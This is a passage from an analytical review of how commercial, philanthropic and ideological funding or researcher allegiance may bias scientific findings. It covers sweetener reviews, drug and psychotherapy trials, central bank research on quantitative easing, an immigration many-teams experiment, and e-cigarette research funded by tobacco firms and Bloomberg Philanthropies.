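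These examples may all be fair, but Mela chose them to support his case, so they can't show how common the problem is. He comes closest to Cope and Allison's method when he cites his own earlier citation analysis. In it, the conclusions of reviews on sweeteners and weight did not consistently match those of the papers they cited, and many reviews cited papers that hadn't addressed the question at all. This is evidence of poor scholarship, but it would be evidence of white hat bias only if the mismatches also tended to be unfavorable to sweeteners.

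Some data on sweetener reviews count against white hat bias. Mandrioli and colleagues, in *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias*, compared 31 reviews of artificially sweetened drinks and weight. Only one of the 23 reviews without industry sponsors had results favourable to the drinks, yet 15 of the 23 had favourable conclusions. Academics with a general prejudice against sweeteners would be unlikely to draw more favourable conclusions than the results warranted. All four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry had favourable conclusions, and all four sponsored by competing industries had unfavourable ones, so some of the hostility to sweeteners comes from commercial competitors.

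Mela replies that industry funding makes no difference to the effect of sweeteners on weight measured in trials. He thinks the bias enters when reviewers decide which evidence to include and how much importance to give it. This fits the pattern in drug research, where the gap between funders shrinks when researchers compare similar studies, but it doesn't show which reviewers make worse choices.

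Little systematic work has followed. In *The impact of investigator bias in nutrition research*, Shyam and Salas-Salvadó (2025) report a "paucity of empirical evidence" on the prevalence and effects of bias from investigators' beliefs. They nevertheless say white hat bias has been identified in research on obesity, breastfeeding and sweeteners, and suggest that it now affects debate about ultra-processed food.

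*White hat bias*, an entry in the online reference work Catalog of Bias, applies the term outside nutrition to a retracted paper on vaping and heart attacks and to autism research that puts diagnosis ahead of support. The autism example stretches the idea, because people on both sides of that debate think their aims are righteous.

The entry also describes a citation analysis of ACTT-1, a trial of the antiviral drug remdesivir for COVID-19. Of 437 articles that cited the trial, 55.8% (about 244) reported only benefits and 6.4% (28) reported only harms. The sample is larger than Cope and Allison's, but the categories are less informative because they show which results an author mentioned, not whether the author exaggerated them. A drug trial exists mainly to find out whether the drug works, so a one-sentence citation will often give that result and leave out the side effects.

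Catalog of Bias accepts that optimism and editors' priorities during the pandemic may have contributed to the imbalance. Commercial interest may have contributed too, since a company was selling remdesivir, and Petticrew and colleagues cite the drug as a case in which commercial influence appears to have distorted the evidence. People who wanted to save lives and people who wanted to sell the drug both had reason to stress its benefits, so we can't separate their influence by counting citations.

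## How can a funding effect be measured when the funder's interest is not money?

Researchers measure a commercial funding effect by collecting studies of the same question, recording each study's funder and conclusion, and checking whether the two are correlated. This method works in principle for any funder, but it requires knowing which conclusion the funder wanted. That is easy to infer when the funder sells a product and much harder when its interest comes from a belief.

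### The standard method

*Relationship between Funding Source and Conclusion among Nutrition-Related Scientific Articles* (Lesser, Ebbeling and colleagues, 2007) applied the method to soft drinks, juice and milk. The team searched for articles published from 1999 to 2003, using fixed inclusion rules, and kept 206. Two members read the abstracts and discussion sections without seeing the titles, authors, journals or funders, and graded each conclusion as favourable, neutral or unfavourable to the drink. A third classified the sponsors without seeing the findings. Without this blinding, a coder who knew that a dairy council had paid for a study might read a cautious sentence about milk as praise.

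The third coder also recorded what each sponsor would want to find. A dairy company gains from good news about milk and from bad news about soft drinks, because children who drink more of one tend to drink less of the other. The team therefore counted an unfavourable article about a competitor's product as favourable to the industry sponsor that had paid for it.

Only 111 of the articles declared their funding. The team excluded those with mixed funding and compared articles funded entirely by industry with articles that had no industry funding. The odds of a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion were 7.61 times as high in the industry group (95% confidence interval 1.27 to 45.73). The interval is wide because the two groups together contained only 76 articles, some of which reached neutral conclusions.

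Merrill Goozner, who classified the sponsors, worked at the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer advocacy group. Under the study's rules, the group would have counted as a non-industry sponsor with nothing at stake if it had funded an article on soft drinks.

### What a cause makes harder

Coders first need to establish which answer a cause funder wanted. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, limited her work to financial interests partly because a company has an interest in one particular drug in a trial, while an academic who wants a large effect could favour either drug. For a foundation, coders have to rely on founding documents, campaign literature and calls for proposals, which should predate the studies. Suppose a foundation pays for five studies of a pesticide, all five find harm, and it then calls for a ban. A coder who reads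 its website afterwards will conclude that it wanted to find harm, when the studies may have persuaded it. The same problem arises in psychotherapy research, where researchers may prefer a therapy because earlier trials showed that it worked, as *The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research* points out.

Coders could use the older documents to classify each funder as wanting one answer, wanting the other, having no preference, or unclear. A foundation that fights poverty would often fall into one of the last two groups, and forcing it into one of the first two would produce a meaningless result. Funders that campaign should be easier to classify. Krimsky observes in *Combating the Funding Effect in Science* (2010) that scientists' intellectual and advocacy interests usually show in their writings or public activities, while their financial interests have traditionally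 been more secret.

Coders also need to know where the money came from. *A systematic mapping of funders of maternal health intervention research 2000–2012* relied on the funders that papers acknowledged, and warns that those funders may have received the money from another donor. *Keep it a secret*, an analysis of leaked tobacco company documents, found evidence that Philip Morris Japan had paid for a university study of smoking cessation through another company, and that the academics later published without declaring the connection. A donor with a cause can also give through a charity that makes its own grants. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, mentions other forms of support, such as free drugs, statistical services and medical writers. A foundation might also pay a researcher's salary for years without funding any particular paper.

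A study can easily be put in the wrong group when its funding source is missing. In *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias*, the review of sweetener research, Mandrioli and colleagues repeated their analysis without the reviews that disclosed no funding, in case industry had paid for some of them. That check is sensible, but applying it to the COMFIT database would exclude many trials because missing funding sources are common there.

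Another problem is separating the funder's influence from the researcher's own belief. A toxicologist who already thought a pesticide harmful might have found harm whoever paid. Coders therefore need a measure of researcher allegiance, a prior commitment to the treatment, theory or policy being tested. National Elf Service's *Researcher allegiance* describes how one team measured it in psychotherapy trials. The team checked whether the investigators had developed or advocated the therapy, or had trained or supervised the therapists. If an article didn't give enough information, the team looked in its references for earlier papers by the same investigators that supported the therapy.

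With a similar measure of toxicologists' beliefs about pesticides, a reviewer could compare committed toxicologists who had the foundation's money with equally committed ones who didn't. The measure would have to use work from before the grant. If the grant changed what a toxicologist believed, adjusting for her later beliefs would hide the grant's influence.

### A worked example of a mixed comparison group

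A reviewer also needs a neutral comparison group, and the usual "non-industry" group may include studies paid for by cause funders. The numbers below are invented to show how much this can matter. They describe studies of a single product, some funded by its maker and some by its opponents.

| Studies | Favourable to the product | Odds | Odds ratio against neutral studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50 of 100 (50%) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
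| Industry-funded | 80 of 100 (80%) | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Cause-funded | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| "Non-industry" (neutral and cause-funded combined) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Compared with the neutral studies, the industry studies have an odds ratio of 4. A reviewer who doesn't look for cause funders will instead compare the industry studies with the neutral and cause-funded studies combined, and will get 4 divided by 0.67, which is 6. The industry studies are the same in both comparisons, but the second doesn't show the cause funder's own odds ratio of 0.43, so a reader would attribute the whole gap to industry.

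A cause funder can also make industry look less biased. If this funder liked the product, as a patients' charity might like a new drug, and 70% of its studies were favourable, the combined group would be 60% favourable and the industry odds ratio would fall to about 2.7.

Hidden funding causes a related error. Suppose a reviewer correctly identifies the 100 cause-funded studies in the table, but the neutral group includes another 100 studies, with the same results, that the same funder paid for through intermediaries. The cause funder's odds ratio would then be 0.64 instead of 0.43, so its bias would look weaker than it is.

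The remedy is to remove cause-funded studies from the comparison group and recalculate. Government agencies with a mission may also need separate treatment. Lesser and colleagues set a precedent by putting the US Department of Agriculture, which helps promote farm products, in an "industry-associated" category. But some subjects may then have few neutral studies left. Nejstgaard and colleagues removed meta-analyses from COMFIT if all their trials had the same type of funding, because there was nothing to compare. A field funded entirely by one foundation would have the same problem.

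### Designs that get closer to the cause

Even with a perfectly neutral comparison group, a difference in findings could have several causes. One is grantee selection, in which a funder picks researchers who already hold its view or are likely to reach it. Another is pressure, in which funded researchers change, soften or withhold findings to please the funder or keep its money. The funders may also have paid for studies of different things.

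Oostrom dealt with the last possibility by comparing trials of the same pairs of psychiatric drugs under different funders. For example, Wyeth was the sole funder of 14 trials that compared its antidepressant Effexor with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across 509 published trials, a drug's measured advantage was 0.17 standard deviations larger when its manufacturer was involved, which is 49% of the average advantage of 0.35. Companies did test more effective drugs and choose weaker competitors, but neither practice can explain this difference, because Oostrom compared trials of the same drugs.

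The estimate that publication bias explains most of the effect is much rougher, and Oostrom calls it a back-of-the-envelope exercise. She assumed that each trial in her sample was one of four that had taken place, and that the missing trials resembled the few unpublished ones she could find. On those assumptions, including the missing trials would cut the effect by about 90%.

She also found that the effect was 39% for drug pairs where at least one trial had no company funding, but 83% when she compared only company-funded trials. She attributes the difference to rival companies wanting opposite results, which puts two biases into the comparison, whereas researchers running unsponsored trials had no reason to favour either drug. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*, an earlier study of cholesterol-lowering drugs, found that among industry-sponsored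 trials, the odds of a significant result in favour of the test drug were about 20 times as high (4.37 to 92.98) when its own maker had paid. A comparison between a manufacturer's studies and a hostile charity's would combine two biases in the same way.

Oostrom's design could work for a mission-driven funder if others had evaluated the same intervention, such as one school curriculum. But it compares different researchers studying the same intervention, so it can't separate the effect of a funder choosing sympathetic researchers from the effect of pressuring them.

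Two other designs can help separate selection from pressure. One follows the same researchers before and after a grant. If a toxicologist found harm in most of her studies before the foundation paid her and in the same proportion afterwards, the foundation selected her for a view she already held, or at least did nothing to change it. If her findings shifted towards harm after the grant, pressure becomes more plausible. This design also removes fixed differences between researchers, which can be considerable. For instance, Leuz, Malani and colleagues found in *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?* (2023) that drug companies tend to work with higher-quality authors.

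The toxicologist's views may have shifted after the grant because of new evidence rather than pressure from the funder, so the analysis should include similar researchers who had no grant over the same years. She may also have responded to the pressure earlier, by adjusting her work before she applied, and the comparison would miss that.

The other design compares applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one. A foundation that ranks 60 applications and funds 20 has little reason to prefer number 20 to number 21, so researchers close to the line should hold similar views on average. If the winners later reached the foundation's preferred answer more often, selection would be an unlikely explanation and pressure a likelier one, although a grant can also change findings without bias by paying for a bigger study. An analyst could use the same records to test for selection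 by checking whether applicants who already agreed with the foundation had received better scores.

For a foundation that holds open competitions, the most informative design is probably to compare applicants who scored just above the funding cutoff with those who scored just below it. The foundation would have to release the names and scores of rejected applicants, and there would have to be enough applicants near the cutoff. The design can't be used where a foundation invites the people it wants to fund.

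An analyst should also count how many papers grant recipients publish, because increasing the output of selected researchers can tilt a literature without changing anyone's findings. *Political Hegemony, Imitation Isomorphism, and Project Familiarity* (2024) examined 9,501 grants in the US social sciences and found that funding increased researchers' output and impact. It measured publications and citations, not conclusions.

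### Which side is wrong

None of these designs shows which group's findings are correct. In the invented example, the neutral studies favour the product half the time, but the product could still be as good as the industry studies suggest or as bad as the campaigners fear. Krimsky argued in *Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Bias Research?* (2012) that social scientists who find a funding effect should not assume by default that bias caused it.

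One dispute that Oostrom describes shows how hard it can be to tell whether funding influenced a result. In 1996 an unsponsored meta-analysis concluded that St John's wort, a herbal supplement, worked better than a placebo for mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, then backed a trial that found the herb ineffective for major depression. The trial's investigators criticised the earlier research for its drug doses and blinding, and critics of the trial replied that its patients were too severely depressed for a fair test. Pfizer had an obvious interest in the result, but both findings could be correct because they concern different patients.

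Even a very large difference in conclusions between sponsored and other research can't be interpreted without outside evidence. At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), Bero said that reviews sponsored by the tobacco industry were almost 90 times more likely to conclude that second-hand smoke was not harmful. We know the industry's reviews were wrong because other research has established the harm.

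The most direct test is therefore to wait for better evidence and see whose earlier estimates were closer. For example, a company's studies might put a treatment's benefit at ten points on some scale, while studies funded by a charity opposed to the treatment put it at zero. If a large preregistered trial that neither side paid for then finds a benefit of four points, the company's estimate was off by six points and the charity's by four. The later evidence has to be independent of the earlier studies, so the consensus on sweetened drinks was a weak standard for Litman and colleagues to use. The test cannot show whether selection or pressure caused the errors.

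Researchers can occasionally test for bias by comparing treatments that should work equally well. In *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?*, Munder, Flückiger and colleagues (2012) asked whether psychotherapy researchers get better results for their favourite therapies because they are biased or because they favour the better therapies. They examined 29 comparisons between versions of trauma-focused therapy that they regarded as equally effective. If researchers simply favoured the better therapies, their preferences should not have predicted the results of these comparisons, but they explained 12% of the variation. This inference depends on the therapies really being equally effective. To test a foundation in this way, a reviewer would need a set of equally effective programmes, only some of which the foundation had championed.

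## What do the measurements show for non-commercial funders and committed researchers?

Much of the evidence on non-commercial bias is indirect. Researchers have compared non-profit with for-profit funding, central bankers with academics, and psychotherapy researchers who favour a treatment with those who don't. None of these comparisons is between a foundation with a known view and a neutral funder. A direct test might compare how groups evaluate their own meat-reduction campaigns with how outsiders evaluate the same campaigns.

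### Non-profit funding of medical trials

The closest comparisons involve non-profit money, although only some of it comes from foundations. In one, published in *JAMA* in 2006, Paul Ridker and Jose Torres of Harvard Medical School collected randomised cardiovascular trials that compared one treatment with another and had appeared in three leading medical journals between 2000 and 2005. According to HealthDay's *For-Profit Funding May Bias Clinical Trials*, the newer treatment did better in 49% of the 104 trials with only non-profit funding, 56.5% of the 62 with joint funding and 67.2% of the 137 with only for-profit funding. The odds of a result favouring the newer treatment were therefore about 2.1 times as high with for-profit as with non-profit funding. Among the 205 drug trials, the shares were 39.5% for non-profit and 65.5% for for-profit funding, an odds ratio of about 2.9. MDedge,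 another medical news service, gives larger groups that add up to 349 trials instead of 324, but similar percentages.

The 49% figure's closeness to half is not a sign of neutrality, because there is no reason to expect unbiased trials to split evenly. The other 51% includes trials that found no difference as well as trials that favoured the older treatment.

Scientific American's *Can the Source of Funding for Medical Research Affect the Results?* also explains that the non-profit category combines foundations with state and federal agencies. These figures therefore can't show how foundations alone compare.

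*The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials* measured how much better patients did on the treatment than on the control in trials from 2013 to 2015. The odds ratio for a good outcome was 1.92 in for-profit trials (95% confidence interval 1.72 to 2.14), 1.32 in non-profit trials (1.26 to 1.39) and 1.34 in trials with mixed funding (1.25 to 1.43). The for-profit odds ratio was about 1.45 times the non-profit one.

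The gap between for-profit and non-profit funding was much wider for surrogate outcomes (measurements such as blood pressure that stand in for illness or death) than for clinical outcomes. For surrogate outcomes, the odds ratios were 3.72 with for-profit funding and 1.62 with non-profit funding. For clinical outcomes, they were 1.50 and 1.27, a ratio of about 1.18. The trials' results varied far more than chance would explain, which suggests that the two kinds of funder paid for quite different trials.

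### Mobile phone radiation

Research on possible harms from mobile phones offers a more revealing comparison, because industry wants to find no effect and some charities may want to find one. *Source of Funding and Results of Studies of Health Effects* (Huss, Egger and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 59 laboratory experiments that exposed volunteers to the kind of radiation phones emit and measured outcomes such as brain activity, hormone levels and performance on cognitive tests. The review recorded whether each study reported at least one statistically significant effect.

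Four of the 12 studies with only industry funding reported one (33%), compared with nine of the 11 with funding from public agencies or charities (82%). The odds ratio was 0.11 (0.02 to 0.78), based on only 23 studies.

Huss and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't tell which kind of funding produced more accurate results. They wrote that studies funded by agencies or charities might overestimate the effects of radiation if researchers with an environmentalist agenda were more likely to get that funding. They can't test this with their data because they grouped charities with public agencies. They also excluded a study funded by a company that made shielding devices and so had a commercial interest in finding harm.

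Their measure allows a rough check of whether either group reported an unusual number of positive results. If phone radiation had no effect, a study that tested ten unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% level would have a 40% chance of at least one significant result. The public and charity studies reported a median of ten outcomes, yet 82% of these studies had at least one significant result. The industry studies reported a median of 17.5 outcomes, which would give about a 59% chance, yet only 33% of them had one.

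So unless the radiation has real effects, the public and charity studies probably reported too many positive results. The industry studies reported fewer positive results than expected even if the radiation has no effects, although with 12 studies this could be chance. These calculations are crude, because the outcomes within a study are often related and the number of outcomes ranged from one to 80.

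The groups also ran different experiments. Industry studies exposed people for a median of 180 minutes, compared with 20 in the public and charity group, and no industry study used cognitive tests. Huss and colleagues adjusted for such differences and the result hardly changed, but they had too few studies to adjust for more than one difference at a time.

The industry-only studies look like the exception. The best evidence for this comes from the 14 studies with both industry and other funding, which had the highest quality overall. Ten of them (71%) reported a significant effect, as did 77% of the 22 studies that didn't report their funding. However, a general preference for positive findings could have inflated the results of all the studies not funded solely by industry.

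### Central banks and their own policy

A central bank has no product to sell, but its reputation depends partly on whether its policies work. In *Fifty shades of QE*, Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues (2021) examined whether this affects its researchers' findings on quantitative easing (QE), in which a central bank buys large amounts of government bonds and other assets to stimulate the economy. They found 54 papers that estimated QE's effects on output or prices in the United States, the United Kingdom or the euro area, and compared authors employed by central banks with other authors, whom they called academics.

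On average, the papers estimated that QE raised output by 1.57% at its peak. A paper written entirely by central bankers gave an estimate 0.72 percentage points higher than one written entirely by academics, after adjustment for the country studied and the number and experience of the authors. For the price level, the average estimate was 1.42% and the gap was 1.28 points. Every central bank paper found a statistically significant effect on output, but only half of the academic papers did. Central bankers also used more positive adjectives in their abstracts.

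Looking for reasons, Fabo and colleagues found that central bankers who reported larger effects on output had better careers afterwards. An estimate one standard deviation higher was associated with a gain of about half a rank, such as half the step from economist to senior economist. In a survey of 24 central banks, 38% said management always reviewed research papers before release, and another 21% said it often did. Few foundations have this much control over the people they fund, so the study is a better guide to a charity's in-house research than to research it funds through grants.

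The leaders of the Bundesbank, the German central bank, opposed QE, and papers with Bundesbank co-authors found QE less effective than academic papers did. If central banks simply attracted economists who believe in government intervention, the Bundesbank's researchers should have been optimistic about QE too. However, the result is statistically weak, and the Bundesbank may attract sceptical economists without pressuring them.

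Fabo and colleagues also found no sign that central bankers rated their own bank's programme more generously than another bank's. This counts against the idea that they were defending their employers, though few papers covered more than one country. The academics weren't a neutral comparison group. They need publications, and journals prefer significant results, which would tend to push the academics' estimates up and hide part of any bias among central bankers.

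Weale and Wieladek (2023), in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited*, challenged the size of the gap. They used methods that give less weight to extreme values than ordinary regression does. The gaps for output and prices then shrank to less than half their original size, and neither was statistically significant. Martin Weale had served on the Bank of England's interest-rate committee, and one of his own studies had reported some of the largest estimates, so these methods gave less weight to his own work.

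Fabo and colleagues replied in a second paper, *Fifty shades of QE* (2023). They estimated the gap at many points in the distribution and found it positive at all of them, but mostly not significant. For the peak effect on output, the gap was 0.77 percentage points at the 10th percentile and 1.87 at the 90th. They argued against giving the outliers less weight, because these papers had appeared in good journals and central bankers such as Ben Bernanke had cited them in speeches.

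That is a good reason to care about the outliers, but it doesn't show that the typical central bank paper is biased. If a few influential papers account for most of the gap, the average is a poor guide to the other authors' work. Weale and Wieladek confirmed the difference in tone but didn't re-examine the difference in how often papers found significant effects or the link with careers. The original study is moderate evidence that an institution's stake in its own policy affects its research, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

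Fabo and colleagues also mention cases at the World Bank, which lends and gives aid to poorer countries. Senior officials reportedly blocked a study that had passed internal review, which found that recipient countries' deposits in financial havens rose after the bank paid out aid. The bank eventually released the study in 2020. An outside evaluation in 2006 had concluded that the bank gave great prominence to internal research that favoured its positions and ignored research that didn't.

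### Psychotherapists and their preferred treatments

In psychotherapy trials that compare two therapies, the investigators' allegiance predicts which one does better, even without a funder that wants a particular answer. Estimates of the strength of this association are now much lower than they once were. Leichsenring, Abbass and colleagues (2016) cite a 1999 analysis by Luborsky and colleagues in which allegiance explained 69% of the variation in outcomes. Munder, Brütsch and colleagues (2013), in *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research*, pooled the existing meta-analyses and found an average correlation of about 0.26. Squaring that gives about 7% of the variation, roughly a tenth of Luborsky's figure.

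According to *allegiance effects* (2016), a blog post about the 2013 overview, meta-analysts who believed in the allegiance effect were more likely to find it, so even the lower figure may be somewhat too high. Still, Munder and colleagues' test of equally effective therapies suggests that at least part of the association is bias.

In *Testing the allegiance bias hypothesis*, Munder, Gerger and colleagues (2011) looked for a mechanism in 79 comparisons of therapies for depression or post-traumatic stress disorder. Allegiance predicted the results more strongly where research quality was low. *The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research* suggests one way this could happen. If the investigators are enthusiastic about one therapy, the therapists may deliver it with more commitment than they give its rival, which would make the comparison unfair even though the data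 were accurate.

This can change which treatment seems better. *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* looked at humanistic therapies, including supportive counselling in which the therapist gives little direction. Researchers with an allegiance against these therapies ran a large share of the trials, and many trials used a version that wasn't a full, genuine treatment. After controlling for allegiance, an earlier analysis had concluded that supportive counselling worked as well as other therapies for depression.

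A foundation could produce the same pattern by paying only advocates of one therapy. But better methods should reduce this bias, whereas differences on standard quality checks did not explain the gap between drug company trials and other trials.

### Research teams with the same immigration data

Psychotherapy researchers collect their own data, so their preferences can influence both the treatment and the analysis. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) tried to isolate the influence on analysis. They reused an experiment in which 158 researchers in 71 teams received the same survey data and tested whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before they began, the researchers said whether they thought immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams produced 1,253 estimates.

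The average estimate was 0.014 for pro-immigration teams, −0.008 for moderate ones and −0.019 for anti-immigration ones. Borjas and Breznau call the raw difference of 0.033 between the pro- and anti-immigration teams small. After they adjusted for the teams' size, skills, experience and academic disciplines, the difference grew to 0.085, with a standard error of 0.031. The adjusted difference is equivalent to moving from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of the adjusted estimates.

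Five research design choices accounted for about two-thirds of the adjusted difference. They included whether to measure immigration as the number of foreign-born residents or as the yearly inflow, and whether to use every available country. Other participants, who graded the designs without knowing whose they were, gave the moderate teams the best marks on average and the pro-immigration teams the worst.

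The original analysis of the experiment found that researchers' characteristics did not explain the differences in results. Borjas and Breznau say this was because the analysis controlled for the teams' design choices. If ideology affects results through those choices, controlling for them removes the effect. This argument is sound, but it doesn't establish that ideology affected the results.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the numbers but rejected the conclusion. The adjusted result relies on comparing teams within categories of academic discipline, which effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams that were each alone in their category. Those estimates contradicted the claimed pattern, and when Auspurg and Brüderl restored them, the effect was no longer statistically significant. It also disappeared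 when they used the original experiment's method of constructing and weighting the outcomes.

Borjas and Breznau replied in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026) that there was no coding error and that their conclusions needed no correction. In a preprint of the reply, they took it as a possible sign of bias that Auspurg and Brüderl had rechecked more than ten studies and found every one fragile.

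Borjas and Breznau ran 883 models and found an effect in 88.2% of them, using a lenient 10% significance threshold. Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 and found no effect in 81, according to *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post about the dispute. These counts don't settle the dispute, because each side chose which models to include. The more serious problem is that the raw difference is small and the adjusted one depends on how the analyst classifies a few teams. Only nine of the 71 teams were anti-immigration, so a few can make a large difference. The experiment is weak evidence that ideology biased the results, whether or not the classification counts as an error.

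It isn't clear which answer the pro-immigration researchers wanted. A commenter on the blog post points out that some libertarians favour immigration partly because it might reduce support for welfare. These libertarians and many academics on the left would all have told the experimenters that immigration laws should be relaxed, but a finding that immigration undermines social programmes would please the libertarians and disappoint the academics.

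The experiment also had no funder, and the teams had little at stake because they weren't writing their own papers. They all first reproduced an earlier study that had found no effect, which may have kept their estimates close to zero. A foundation that paid for a study it planned to use in a campaign would create much stronger incentives.

The results are in different units, so the table can't rank them by size.

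| Study | Comparison | Result | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridker and Torres | For-profit and non-profit cardiovascular trials | Newer treatment favoured in 67.2% and 49% | Type of funding, with foundations and governments combined |
| *The association of funding source on effect size* | For-profit and non-profit trials, 2013–2015 | Odds ratios for a good outcome of 1.92 and 1.32 | Type of funding, mixed with differences in what the trials tested |
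| Huss and colleagues | Industry studies of phone radiation and public or charity ones | Significant effect in 33% and 82% | Industry funding, with any charity bias hidden in the comparison group |
| Fabo and colleagues | Central bank and academic papers on QE | Peak effect on output 0.72 percentage points higher in central bank papers; less than half that with less weight on outliers | Working for an institution with a stake in the policy, including who chooses to work there |
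| Munder and colleagues | Researchers' allegiance and therapy outcomes | Correlation of about 0.26 | Prior commitment, whoever paid |
| Borjas and Breznau | Pro- and anti-immigration teams with the same data | Raw difference 0.033; adjusted difference 0.085, disputed | Political views during analysis, without a funder |

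## What happened in e-cigarette research, where industry and philanthropy want opposite answers?

Tobacco and vaping companies gain if smokers and governments accept e-cigarettes as a safer substitute for cigarettes, while Bloomberg Philanthropies, the foundation of the billionaire Michael Bloomberg, has spent heavily to restrict e-cigarettes. If commitment to a cause can bias research the way a financial interest does, e-cigarette studies should be a good place to look for that bias.

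The dispute is about tobacco harm reduction, the idea that smokers should switch to less dangerous products such as e-cigarettes or snus, a moist tobacco placed under the lip. Supporters argue that smoke causes most of the disease and nicotine very little. Opponents doubt that e-cigarettes help people quit, worry about long-term harm, and fear that teenagers who would never have smoked will become addicted. A person could believe, without contradiction, that vaping helps smokers and that shops should stop selling mango-flavoured e-cigarettes.

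### The money on each side

Philip Morris International launched the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World in 2017 and pledged it nearly $1 billion. The Foundation is a hybrid funder because its stated mission is to end smoking and its money came from a company that sells cigarettes and their alternatives. Legg, Clift and Gilmore (2023), in *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World’s scientific outputs*, followed it for four years and collected more than 700 documents and other items. The original pledge agreement tied the money to research on harm reduction and described the Foundation as "free from influence" by the company. In 2020 the wording became "free from improper influence", and a new clause allowed the Foundation to exchange information with its donor. Legg and colleagues take this as a sign that the company was exerting influence, but the clause shows only that the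 company could have influenced the Foundation.

The evidence about publication is stronger. In 2020 the journal *Drugs and Alcohol Today* ran nine papers on the international tobacco control treaty, all by the Foundation's grantees or staff. The journal didn't declare that its editor-in-chief and the guest editor both had financial links to the Foundation. The publisher later attached an expression of concern to all nine papers.

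The Foundation has since become Global Action to End Smoking. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Knowledge Action Change*, Philip Morris International was its only funder under a pledge that ran from 2018 to 2023, and it still operates mostly on investments built up with the company's money. That history is easy to miss in a conflict of interest statement. In *Smoking Cessation Inertia in Diabetes Care*, one author declares a scholarship and a fellowship from Knowledge-Action-Change, a British organisation. The statement describes both that organisation and Global Action as "independent", so a coder who didn't know the history would record two charities and no tobacco company.

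On the other side, Bloomberg Philanthropies had committed nearly $1 billion by 2021 to fighting tobacco worldwide, mostly in poor and middle-income countries. In September 2019, Michael Bloomberg and Matthew Myers, president of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, announced a three-year, $160 million campaign against vaping by children and called for a national ban on flavoured e-cigarettes. Bloomberg also gave $9.4 million of his own money to two anti-vaping referendum campaigns in San Francisco, 84% of what they raised. Vaping and tobacco companies spent far more but lost both referendums.

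This money paid for advocacy, so it wouldn't normally appear in a scientific paper's funding statement, but it did reach organisations that interpret research for the public. The American Lung Association, the American Heart Association and the American Cancer Society receive Bloomberg grants, either directly or through Tobacco-Free Kids. The Cancer Society used to tell smokers that switching completely to e-cigarettes was better than continuing to smoke, and later told them not to use e-cigarettes to quit. It attributed the change to the growth of vaping and the lack of federal regulation, and the grants alone don't show that it had another reason.

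Some prominent figures in tobacco control think the campaign is a mistake. Kenneth Warner, a founding board member of the anti-smoking Truth Initiative, helped build a computer model of smoking deaths in the United States in which e-cigarettes prevented more deaths than they caused under all but the worst assumptions. Kelly Henning, who leads public health work at Bloomberg Philanthropies, calls the dramatic rise in use by children a huge crisis. Myers says the harm to children far outweighs any documented benefit to adult smokers. Bloomberg suggested on television that a child who vaped might lose 10 or 15 IQ points, but there is no good evidence for this claim.

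Supporters of vaping say they are badly outspent. Filter's *Safer-Nicotine Consumer Groups Have Almost No Funding Worldwide* reports that 52 consumer groups had about $310,000 between them in the last full year, and that 31 had no funding. But consumer groups' budgets are a poor measure of what that side spends, because the Philip Morris-financed foundation awarded more than $1 million in 2017 and 2018 to Knowledge-Action-Change alone. Knowledge-Action-Change produced the count of consumer groups' funding, and the foundation has also given money to Filter.

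Legg and colleagues, who criticize the Foundation, work at the University of Bath. The university's tobacco research group runs Tobacco Tactics and belongs to STOP, a tobacco industry watchdog that Bloomberg Philanthropies funds. The documents that Legg and colleagues quote are not in doubt, but their interpretation comes from a group with support from a funder that opposes the industry.

### How strongly industry money predicts conclusions

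Hendlin, Vora and colleagues (2019) published the largest analysis, *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Stance on Tobacco Harm Reduction*. They collected 826 articles published between 1992 and July 2016 and used a list of 29 common arguments to classify each as for harm reduction, against it or neutral. The odds that an article supported harm reduction were 59.4 times as high with tobacco industry money as without it (95% confidence interval 10.1 to infinity). They were 20.9 times as high with money from e-cigarette companies (5.3 to 180.7) and 2.18 times as high with money from drug companies (1.3 to 3.7).

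The odds ratio for tobacco funding depends on very few articles. Of the 59 with tobacco money, 54 supported harm reduction, four were neutral and one opposed it. If two of the supportive articles had opposed it instead, the odds ratio would have been about 20. The size of the association is therefore uncertain, although its direction is clear.

About 61% of the articles were letters, commentaries, editorials and other opinion pieces with no empirical research, so Hendlin and colleagues were in large part measuring how people with industry ties argue. But the pattern was no weaker in the empirical articles. All 32 that had tobacco money and took a side were in favour.

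Hendlin and colleagues also describe a paper that summarised the views of a group of experts and concluded that e-cigarettes were 95% safer than cigarettes. Other writers cited this as a scientific consensus, although the work had tobacco and e-cigarette funding and lacked specific empirical evidence for the number.

A second analysis, *A conflict of interest is strongly associated with tobacco industry-favourable results* (2019), covered 94 laboratory studies of e-cigarette liquid and vapour or of their effects on cells. Two assessors judged the abstracts blind. Potential harm was reported in 95.1% of the papers without a financial conflict of interest, 39.4% of those with one, and 7.7% of those with tobacco industry ties. The odds of finding no harm were 91.5 times as high (10.9 to 771.4) in studies with a strong or moderate conflict as in those with a weak conflict or none.

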